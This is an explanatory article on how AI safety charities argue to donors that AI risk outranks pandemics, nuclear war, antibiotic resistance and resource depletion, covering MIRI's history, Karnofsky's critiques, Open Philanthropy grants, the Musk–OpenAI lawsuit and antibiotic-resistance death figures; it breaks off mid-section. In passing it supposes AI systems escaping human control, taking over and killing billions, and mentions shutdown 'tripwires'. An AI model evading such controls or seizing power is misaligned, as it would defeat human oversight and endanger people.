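# How AI safety organisations make the case to donors for AI risk over other global catastrophic risks

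## The organisations, their donors and the risks they are compared with

AI safety organisations are nonprofits that try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. They depend heavily on donations, and most of their donors could instead fund work to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Many of the organisations therefore argue that AI is more dangerous than these other risks, or that a donation does more good when spent on AI safety.

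AI ethics, a neighbouring movement, works on discrimination, surveillance, job losses and other harms of AI systems already in use. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field, Campos and Schiff treat the two as separate communities with some goals in common. Donors divide along roughly the same line. ABC News reported in 2023 that the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations fund work on problems such as racial bias in face recognition. Money for work on extinction risk has come largely from people who made fortunes in technology.

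### Who asks and who gives

Research institutes are the oldest part of the sector. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 and spent years on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI system do what people want. Redwood Research, a younger institute, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months, supply these institutes with staff. Campos and Schiff explain that philanthropists had to pay for this training because no university taught the subject when the field began, so funders had no degrees or track records to go by.

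Campaign groups address the public and the companies. According to *Open Thread 441*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the field, StopTheRace protests outside AI offices in San Francisco and demands that each chief executive promise to pause development if all the other major companies do. PauseAI also campaigns for a pause. MIRI has moved in the same direction and now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. By September 2026 it was collecting signatures for a march on Washington, which it will hold if 100,000 people sign.

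Pooled funds raise money from several donors and let specialists choose the recipients. One example is Effective Altruism Funds, named after effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works in a similar way, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund just under $900,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $670,000. Open Philanthropy provided about 90% of the money from these three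 funders. Campos and Schiff count this kind of dependence on one donor among the sector's weaknesses and point to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major backer of effective altruism who went to prison for fraud.

Moskovitz and Tuna also fund work on the rival problems. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of their giving has gone to global health. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. So a single funder is partly comparing AI with pandemics within its own budget.

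It is less obvious where small donors should give. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* suggests that billionaires already cover most of the obvious projects, and that small gifts matter mainly to partisan organisations and candidates who cannot take certain kinds of institutional money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors to match the amount of research they do to the size of the gift, and warns small donors against researching so long that they give nothing.

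Rich donors often use advisers when deciding which nonprofits to fund. Some advisers plan a family's giving as a whole, while others, like Mowshowitz, read applications for a fund and recommend grants. He worked more than the required hours for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, but still had to rely on rules of thumb because he could not investigate every promising application seriously. The person who reads a fundraiser's argument most closely may therefore be short of time and advising on someone else's money.

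### From 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). By MIRI's own account, their goal was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. The institute later turned to preventing harm from such systems. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005, while MIRI places it between 2000 and 2003. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have been lethal. He had already published a long document on "Friendly AI" in 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, but he writes that he took up the subject before he really believed that he could fail at it.

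The earlier dates are better supported, though they rest partly on the participants' memories. In 2005 SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that December it began a fundraising drive in which the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000. Thiel's connection with SIAI also led to his investment in DeepMind, whose stated mission was to build AI as capable as people in every area. Yudkowsky introduced him to the company's founders, and he became its first investor.

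The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. That date comes from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024); Campos and Schiff wrongly give 2003. Most of the founding gift came from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought ideas from both institutes to a much wider public.

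Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) named seven organisations that worked on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. FHI and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. Open Philanthropy had by then looked separately into climate change, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biological threats and molecular-scale manufacturing. It mentioned "intelligent machines" only in passing, as one conceivable threat from new technology.

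Large donations began in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit. Galef (2015) announced the gift on the institute's behalf in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. The institute used it, with additional money from Open Philanthropy, to fund 37 research projects, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) also lists Musk and Open Philanthropy as sources of a £1 million grant to FHI and a sister centre in Cambridge. Campos and Schiff date Open Philanthropy's AI programme to 2016, which may be right, but the foundation was already funding this work in 2015. Musk also helped found OpenAI that year, initially as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main grantmaker. In 2020 it granted MIRI $7.7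 million over two years, which per year was more than three times MIRI's entire budget in the 2014 survey.

The wider public took notice of AI risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, with Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google and spoke of his fears about AI. The Center for AI Safety, which got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Funders then moved money towards policy and regulation, and MIRI moved much of its effort from research to public argument.

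FHI closed in April 2024. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising up to $20 million for a single new AI safety organisation, several times the combined annual spending of the general-risk groups of 2014. New donors were also appearing. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stakes. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies among the main funders, along with Tallinn and Moskovitz.

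### The terms of the comparison

A *global catastrophic risk* is a possible event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Definitions differ on how severe the damage must be. In 2014, Open Philanthropy used the term only for events that could change humanity's long-run course for the worse, and noted that some other definitions would include the Second World War.

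An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but an existential one only if the survivors never recovered, so switching between the two terms changes a fundraiser's claim.

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people, its expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or one million deaths. That is twice the toll of an event certain to kill 500,000. Open Philanthropy relied on this reasoning in 2014 when it decided to work on improbable disasters, though it admitted that it had no credible estimates of how likely they were.

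The *marginal dollar* is the next dollar given, and its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of earlier dollars. Suppose a training programme has enough mentors for thirty trainees but only enough money for twenty-nine. The next gift adds a trainee, but later gifts add nobody until the programme finds another mentor.

Some funders build the idea into their procedure. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, each funder draws a curve for each organisation showing how much they would value giving it more money. The funders then take turns giving to whichever organisation ranks highest on their own curves. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, expects it to distribute about $20 million in grants (thezvi, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

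*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who wins a grant for research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If those teams would have found her results anyway, the grant achieved little, however good her papers are.

The same reasoning runs through a long dispute over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that without it OpenAI would have turned to other funders or raised money slightly later, so the grant barely changed the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. The dispute turns on how replaceable the money was, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had declined.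 But if the money was replaceable, Open Philanthropy can claim no credit for anything OpenAI would have done regardless, and its case for the grant rests on the influence alone.

### The risks

AI could cause harm if systems escape human control, or if people use it to build weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Pandemics are worldwide outbreaks of disease, caused by pathogens that arise in nature or in a laboratory. Antibiotic resistance develops as bacteria evolve to survive the drugs that now kill them, which makes ordinary infections and routine surgery dangerous again. Nuclear war would kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and perhaps many more through famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun. Resource depletion occurs when people use up fresh water, soil, fuels or minerals faster than nature renews them or engineers find substitutes.

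### What a donor has to accept

Someone who gives to an AI safety organisation because of such a comparison has accepted five claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and a donor can accept some of them and still have good reason to give elsewhere.

1. **The problem is serious.** AI could do harm on a scale, and with a probability, that deserves attention.
2. **It outranks other problems.** This does not follow from the first claim. The Center for AI Safety's statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a person can sign it and still think either of them the better use of money.
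3. **Work on it helps.** Environmental groups can measure water quality or emissions. Extinction happens at most once, so AI safety funders have to rely on indirect signs, and some work may even backfire: Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit at the centre of the field, shut one of its core programmes partly because it feared that the programme had sped up AI.
4. **This organisation does that work well.** A good cause can have weak charities in it, and in a young field with little formal peer review an outsider has trouble telling which they are.
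5. **It can use the next dollar.** FHI had the reputation and the donors, but in 2020 its faculty at Oxford froze its fundraising and hiring, according to the closing statement that 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes. From then on, a donor who granted the other four claims in full still had little reason to send it money.

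## Stating a mission that a donor can test

The wording of a charity's mission statement determines how much the charity has to prove to donors. An institute that promises to study the dangers of AI has to show that its studies are good, but if it promises to reduce the risk of human extinction more cheaply than anyone else, it has to show that it does better than every other charity working on any extinction risk.

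### What SIAI's objectives left out

In 2010 SIAI's website listed three objectives: to ensure the development of "friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits all of humanity; to prevent unsafe AI from causing harm; and to encourage rational thought about humanity's future. None refers to any other risk, so a donor could agree with all three and still have no reason to prefer SIAI to a group working on nuclear war.

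Jonah Sinick, writing as multifoliaterose, addressed that gap the same year in a post on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. He drew two claims from SIAI's mission statement and Yudkowsky's writings. The priority claim is that promoting friendly AI, opposing unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought is the best way for an organisation with SIAI's resources to prevent an existential catastrophe. The donation claim is that giving to SIAI is the most cost-effective way for donors to reduce existential risk. Sinick was fairly sure that SIAI believed roughly this, but he had to infer it, and he asked the institute to confirm or qualify both claims in public.

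A donor can agree that SIAI was right to prioritise AI and still decide not to donate to it. SIAI's staff knew about AI and would have been of little use in a vaccine laboratory, so AI may well have been the best thing for them to work on. Donors are not limited by the staff's expertise and can fund the vaccine laboratory instead.

Sinick's post dealt only with the priority claim, which he called unproven. He thought any argument for it had to compare estimates of how much AI work reduces existential risk with estimates of what the same effort would achieve against other risks. He knew of no such estimates from SIAI. Reasons to fear AI were not enough, because they don't show how much SIAI could do about AI or how much anyone could do about the other risks.

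Sinick considered supporters' reasons for prioritising AI risk. Yudkowsky expected people to build superhuman AI within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Sinick granted that the priority claim would be true if Yudkowsky was right, but he had found no detailed argument for this timeline. Supporters also said that AI risk was neglected and that a friendly AI would deal with the other risks, but neither point persuaded him. Some added that nuclear war or resource shortages would probably leave survivors and so were not existential risks. Sinick replied that a catastrophe can be existential even if people survive it.

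Yudkowsky had also told a doubter that people outside LessWrong came nowhere near its standards of rationality. Sinick took this as an appeal to intelligence and answered with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. Grothendieck left his institute in 1970, founded an ecological group to help humanity survive, and proved hopeless at politics. Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had appealed to rationality, not intelligence, and that a very clever person can be irrational. They may be right, but a donor also needs outside evidence that a charity is rational, and Yudkowsky offered none in his reply.

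Sinick concluded that SIAI could make the priority claim credibly but not confidently, and that overconfidence would put people off the whole subject. He thought too little information was available in 2010 to rank the risks. By that standard, no charity working on a rival risk could have claimed first place either. The standard is demanding, but a charity that calls itself "most cost-effective" is making a quantitative claim, and donors can reasonably ask for the figures.

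In February 2014 Sinick added a note to the post saying that SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, had evolved substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied to it. He did not explain which changes had persuaded him or point to a comparison of the kind he had asked for. The note makes it unfair to use the 2010 post against the later MIRI, but it is not evidence that AI work won such a comparison.

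### Karnofsky's case against one charity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors. A reader then asked whether even a small reduction in existential risk would do more good than the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the statement taken literally, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should fund existential-risk charities. He thought the arguments he kept hearing would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. He had more trust in projects that expected visible results fairly soon, because their supporters could find out if they were wrong.

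When Karnofsky (2011) asked SIAI's staff to list all their activities, one answer was a plan for a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of research on popular subjects such as nutrition. Such a panel might have been useful, but it had little to do with AI. He put similar questions to Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, and they discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it departed from expected behaviour (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet put an exact value on such tools, since nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

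Karnofsky's long critique followed in 2012, and part of it concerned SIAI's theory of AI. He argued that even an AI with carefully chosen "friendly" goals would be extraordinarily dangerous. He thought SIAI had ignored a safer option, "tool" AI, which would suggest plans and leave people to carry them out. He also thought the scenario SIAI feared required too many specific things to happen together.

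Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, agreed that friendly AI was hard to build but thought that not trying would be worse. He replied that tools could go wrong in hidden ways, and that companies would have commercial reasons to turn them into agents that act by themselves. Either way, he argued, the world would need the kind of specialists SIAI wanted to employ. He also thought the argument didn't need a very specific scenario, only that machines would one day do most tasks, that they might not do what people wanted, and that work begun now could make a good outcome more likely.

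The rest of the critique concerned SIAI as an organisation, and it would apply even if Muehlhauser was right about AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a repost of that part, starts with the institute's failure to make its own case. SIAI had published an enormous amount without clearly answering objections Karnofsky regarded as basic. It also had few impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement by either man endorsing SIAI's specific views. Muehlhauser largely conceded both points. He said that clear writing required money and staff who were hard to find, and that SIAI had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

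Karnofsky also complained that SIAI avoided tests. Its goals were either small and administrative, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers, and meeting them would not show whether the institute was making AI safer. He suggested that it try to produce something outsiders could recognise as an achievement, perhaps a commercial product. Muehlhauser thought that most products would distract SIAI from its work, and that a group making thirty-year forecasts could not expect quick feedback. Slow feedback is a problem for any research on distant risks, and it gives donors more reason to look for earlier results, such as papers that independent experts find useful.

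Karnofsky saw no good evidence that SIAI's staff and supporters were unusually rational, as they seemed to believe. He feared that this belief led them to blame their critics' reasoning instead of improving their own arguments, and to hire people who already agreed with them. Muehlhauser still thought his colleagues were more rational than most people, but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that SIAI's leaders had sometimes been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation.

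The most direct complaint for a donor who had given because of the mission was that SIAI spent most of its time on something else. It said it wanted to build friendly AI or develop the theory behind it, but its staff published little and gave much of their attention to blog posts and rationality training. Muehlhauser explained that the institute had first needed to build a movement. A research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians, and SIAI had neither the money nor the people. That plan is coherent, but donors could not have inferred it from the three objectives or judged its progress by looking for research.

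In 2009 two employees stole $118,803 from SIAI, 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for the year. In his reply, Muehlhauser reported that SIAI had won court judgments against both of them and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

Karnofsky said that he would be extremely wary of such an organisation even if he believed fully in its mission and saw nobody else pursuing it. He argued that when people estimate what a new project might achieve, they think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones, and so expect too much of an untested charity. A donor who picks the better cause can still do less good by picking a weak charity. Suppose that a dollar does twice as much good at a typical AI safety charity as at a typical pandemic charity. If one particular AI charity is only a third as effective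 as its peers, a dollar given to it does two-thirds as much good as a dollar given to the typical pandemic charity.

Muehlhauser accepted that the steps were separate and addressed them in order: existential risk matters greatly, AI is probably the most important such risk, and SIAI can do several kinds of work on it more efficiently than others can. For the last step, he compared SIAI with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was better at academic publishing and at reaching policymakers. SIAI could hire people with unusual backgrounds and try odd projects, including Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and programmers from around the world. These examples make it plausible that SIAI had a role of its own, but he did not estimate their cost or compare SIAI with any group working on another risk.

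The two also disagreed about what a donor should do. Karnofsky suggested paying into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later, and waiting for a better organisation. Muehlhauser replied that the charity that holds the account has no duty to follow the donor's wishes, and that repairing SIAI would be easier than starting again. He added that SIAI should probably close if someone built a group that was better at the same work and just as flexible.

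Comments on the original critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, contain the frankest account of SIAI's management. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over, he phoned SIAI's advisers and learned that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. He said he had fixed most problems by reading what experts recommended and doing it. One commenter inferred that if SIAI had overlooked basic books on running a nonprofit, it might also have overlooked something basic in its disagreements with AI researchers. Others thought such problems were normal for a charity started by volunteers, and admired the institute for handing control to a newcomer.

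By October 2013 MIRI's work was closer to its stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky asking again what each person was working on. Yudkowsky planned to write up the open problems in friendly AI, and a colleague was extending mathematical work from a workshop the year before.

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell project. In 2016 it made its first general grant to MIRI, of $500,000, while expressing strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, after an outside expert praised one of MIRI's papers, and its 2020 grant was about twice as large. Open Philanthropy had clearly changed its assessment, but this does not prove the 2012 objections wrong, because Muehlhauser had accepted several of them and changed MIRI in response.

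### Narrow and broad missions

AI safety organisations differ in how much they promise. MIRI now demands a halt, but for years it said it wanted smarter-than-human AI to have a positive impact. The Center for AI Safety has described its mission as reducing "societal-scale" risks from AI. That phrase covers both extinction and large disasters that humanity would survive, so the centre can justify work on AI-assisted weapons without showing that they could kill everyone.

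Other organisations cover several risks. The Future of Life Institute has said it wants to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks, a mission that allows it to work on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge University, studies dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation and looks for ways to reduce them.

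A narrow mission lets a donor know what the money is for and complain if it goes elsewhere, as Karnofsky did about SIAI. But it also makes it harder for a charity to respond to new evidence. If pandemics came to look much worse than AI, MIRI could not become a biosecurity group without giving up most of its staff's expertise, and the staff would have an obvious motive to doubt the evidence. Donors therefore have to compare the risks themselves, both before giving and later.

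A broad organisation can move its staff and money as the evidence changes, which suits a donor who cannot decide which risk is worst. But almost anything it does will fit its mission. Someone who gives to the Future of Life Institute because of nuclear war may find that the gift paid for AI policy, which also fits the institute's mission. Such a donor should ask how the organisation divided last year's budget between the risks, and what would change that split next year. The flexibility is of little value if nobody there can answer the second question.

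The choice between "existential" and "global catastrophic" risk affects the comparison in a similar way. *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a discussion of which of the two deserves attention, in which Karnofsky chose global catastrophic risks. A funder who shares his view can give full weight even to a pandemic that humanity would recover from. The narrower term, "existential", therefore tends to favour AI, and a fundraiser who uses it should be ready to defend it.

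Organisations of either kind can make their promises easier to check by adding a short-term goal to the long-term one. "We make AI safe for humanity" gives a donor nothing to check next year. A training charity could say instead that it wants to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction, that it will train thirty researchers this year, and that it will count the year a failure if fewer than fifteen of them are doing safety research twelve months later. The donor would still have to judge whether more researchers would make extinction less likely, but could tell whether the charity had failed by its own standard. Karnofsky could not find such a standard in SIAI's plans.

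### When an organisation changes course

MIRI turned early on from hastening AI to preventing harm from it, and has since changed direction again. In January 2024 it announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and late that year MIRI asked the public for money to spread the same message.

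MIRI's ultimate aim stayed the same in 2024, but donors now need different evidence. A donor in 2017 was betting that MIRI's mathematicians would find something useful and that AI developers would adopt it. A donor today is betting that public argument can persuade governments to stop AI development, and that governments could enforce a ban. An expert reviewer's praise, which helped to win the 2017 grant, is weak evidence for either of these newer claims. Laws, treaties and officials' views would be better evidence, though MIRI would have to show that it had influenced them.

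A charity should change a plan it believes has failed, and MIRI announced its change openly. But donors who valued the mathematics for its own sake, or who think a halt would do harm, no longer have the same reason to give. Before making a large gift, it helps donors to decide whether they are funding the charity's aim or its method, and to tell the charity which.

OpenAI's change involved far more money. DT Next's *OPENAI case* traces its history. Musk and other entrepreneurs founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and pledged $1 billion. They wanted it to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of commercial pressure, and to share its work openly. Training large models proved very expensive. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion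 at first and more than $13 billion over time. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

In 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The foundation then announced a $25 billion programme to cure diseases and protect society against risks from AI. So an organisation that people had funded to develop AI safely became a funder of medical research too.

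### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given money for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to build a business and enrich themselves. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit one has no fair right to, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

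Musk's case against OpenAI depended partly on what it had promised him. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust. In early emails Altman had described altruistic motives, and he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reassured Musk when he was unhappy about the organisation's structure. The judge found the emails highly suggestive, but not enough alone to show that Musk would probably win. The size of the gifts is also uncertain, since OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts them at $38 million.

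OpenAI replied that Musk had known about its plans and was trying to damage a competitor to xAI, the AI company he started in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need a commercial arm to raise enough money. If so, he had approved some form of business, though perhaps not the one OpenAI later built.

The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. He compared his earlier suspicions to fearing that someone might steal a car, which is not grounds for suing until the car is stolen. OpenAI argued that he should have known much sooner. The nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI in less than two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge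 adopted it and dismissed the claims.

No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form required jurors to skip that question if they found that the claims were filed too late. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* is therefore misleading in reporting that the jury rejected Musk's claim of betrayal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) correctly reports that the jury did not rule on the merits.

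Musk has said he will appeal, and that the result will damage charitable giving in America by setting a precedent for looting charities. The judge thinks an appeal would be difficult because when Musk should have known is a question of fact. According to DW, she told the court that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. On 19 May Musk asked her for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. As of Mondaq's account, which runs to at least 10 August, she had not issued one and he had not filed an appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and a mediator the judge appointed in July was trying to settle the whole dispute.

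Most donors could not afford such a lawsuit, and Musk lost his charity claims without getting an answer to the question he cared about. A written agreement made before the gift protects a donor better than friendly emails. The donor can use it to name the gift's purpose, require notice of any change in the charity's legal form, and spread the payments over several years so that the donor can stop paying if the mission changes.

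## Comparing the harm from pandemics, antibiotic resistance, resource depletion and AI

A charity must choose how to measure harm before it can call AI the worst of these risks. It can count the people each risk kills per year, as health charities usually do, or the deaths in a plausible worst case, even if nothing like it has happened. A stricter measure includes only disasters from which civilisation never recovers, and the strictest includes only human extinction.

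A disease that kills a million people a year will kill 100 million in a century, more than the Second World War did, but humanity will survive. An event that kills nobody for 99 years and everyone in the hundredth looks harmless on the first measure until it happens. The table ranks the four risks on each measure by how bad the harm would be, without accounting for how likely it is.

| Harm counted | Order, worst first | Main reason |
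|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year without a major pandemic | Antibiotic resistance, then the other three in no clear order | Resistance kills about a million people a year. AI has not yet caused a mass-casualty disaster. |
| Deaths in a worst case | AI, pandemics, resource depletion, antibiotic resistance | An AI takeover or an engineered pandemic could kill billions quickly. Resistance kills gradually. |
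| Collapse without recovery | AI, then pandemics and resource depletion in disputed order, then antibiotic resistance | A hostile AI could stop survivors from rebuilding. Depletion could leave them without materials they need. |
| Extinction | AI, then engineered pandemics; the others hardly register | Depletion and resistance would almost certainly leave survivors. |

The ranking in the first row is based on death records and statistical models. Nobody has observed the events in the other three rows, so those rankings depend on arguments about how each disaster would unfold. People who think humans could always regain control of an AI would rank AI lower in all three.

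Antibiotic resistance falls from first place to last as the measure gets stricter, from this year's deaths to extinction, and AI rises to first. Only the measure has changed, so a health charity that counts only this year's deaths favours its own cause in the same way as an AI charity that counts only extinctions.

### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. According to Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), overuse speeds this up, and poor infection control lets resistant strains spread.

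Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) give the most complete death toll from antibiotic resistance in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, a Lancet study of 204 countries and territories. They estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, compared with a world in which the same people caught the same infections but the drugs worked. They also estimate that 4.71 million deaths were "associated" with resistance, compared with a world in which those people never caught the resistant infections.

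The University of Oxford (2024) reports 1.2 million deaths from antibiotic resistance in 2019 and "a further 4.95 million" in which resistance played a part. Despite the word "further", the second figure includes the first, so adding them would count 1.2 million deaths twice.

Naghavi and colleagues expect antibiotic resistance to cause 39.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, with a range of 33 to 46 million. That is an average of 1.5 million a year, with 1.91 million in 2050. A British review set up in 2014 projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Its projection also included drug-resistant malaria and HIV, and other scientists criticised its methods. A charity that still quotes it is using a figure about five times as high as the newer one.

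More recent publications have not replaced the Lancet death toll. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that in 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) was still using figures of more than one million and about five million deaths. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarises newer WHO data on how common resistance is. One in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 resisted standard antibiotics, and resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that the WHO tracks. But 48 per cent of countries sent in no data in 2023, and about half of those that did lacked reliable systems.

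Coefficient Giving estimates that antibiotic resistance kills about 700,000 people a year, fewer than in the Lancet model. It counts only 67 per cent of the deaths because many people who die of a resistant infection in hospital were already gravely ill. It takes off another tenth because the model may exaggerate how many lives effective drugs would save in poor countries. The best data come from rich countries, where patients can nearly always get a drug that works.

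The 67 per cent is a rough guess, and its derivation contains a slip. The stated assumption is that resistance was decisive in 70 per cent of the deaths from infections caught outside hospital, but the calculation uses 90 per cent. With 70 per cent, the death toll would be about 600,000.

Coefficient Giving also doubts that deaths will rise as fast as the forecast suggests. They rose by 7.5 per cent between 1990 and 2021, from 1.06 million to 1.14 million, but the forecast is for a rise of about two-thirds by 2050. The past rise was small because large changes offset each other. Naghavi and colleagues calculate that population growth and ageing would have added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year between 1990 and 2019, and that greater resistance would have added almost 700,000. A fall in the death rate from sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to infection, cancelled out nearly all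 of this. Future deaths depend largely on whether that rate keeps falling fast enough to offset the ageing of the population.

This death toll justifies a great deal of charity, but people who study existential risks rarely count antibiotic resistance as one. The deaths come gradually, which gives health services time to respond. Two-thirds of those who die in 2050 will be 70 or older. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that the age-adjusted death rate will fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. They also estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, though that total includes deaths unrelated to resistance.

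In the worst case, antibiotics would stop working altogether. Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, warned in 2012 that this would mean "an end to modern medicine as we know it". The Infectious Diseases Society of America pointed out that the American death rate from infections fell by about 220 per 100,000 people in the first 15 years of antibiotics. It added that organ transplants and much surgery would be impossible without antibiotics.

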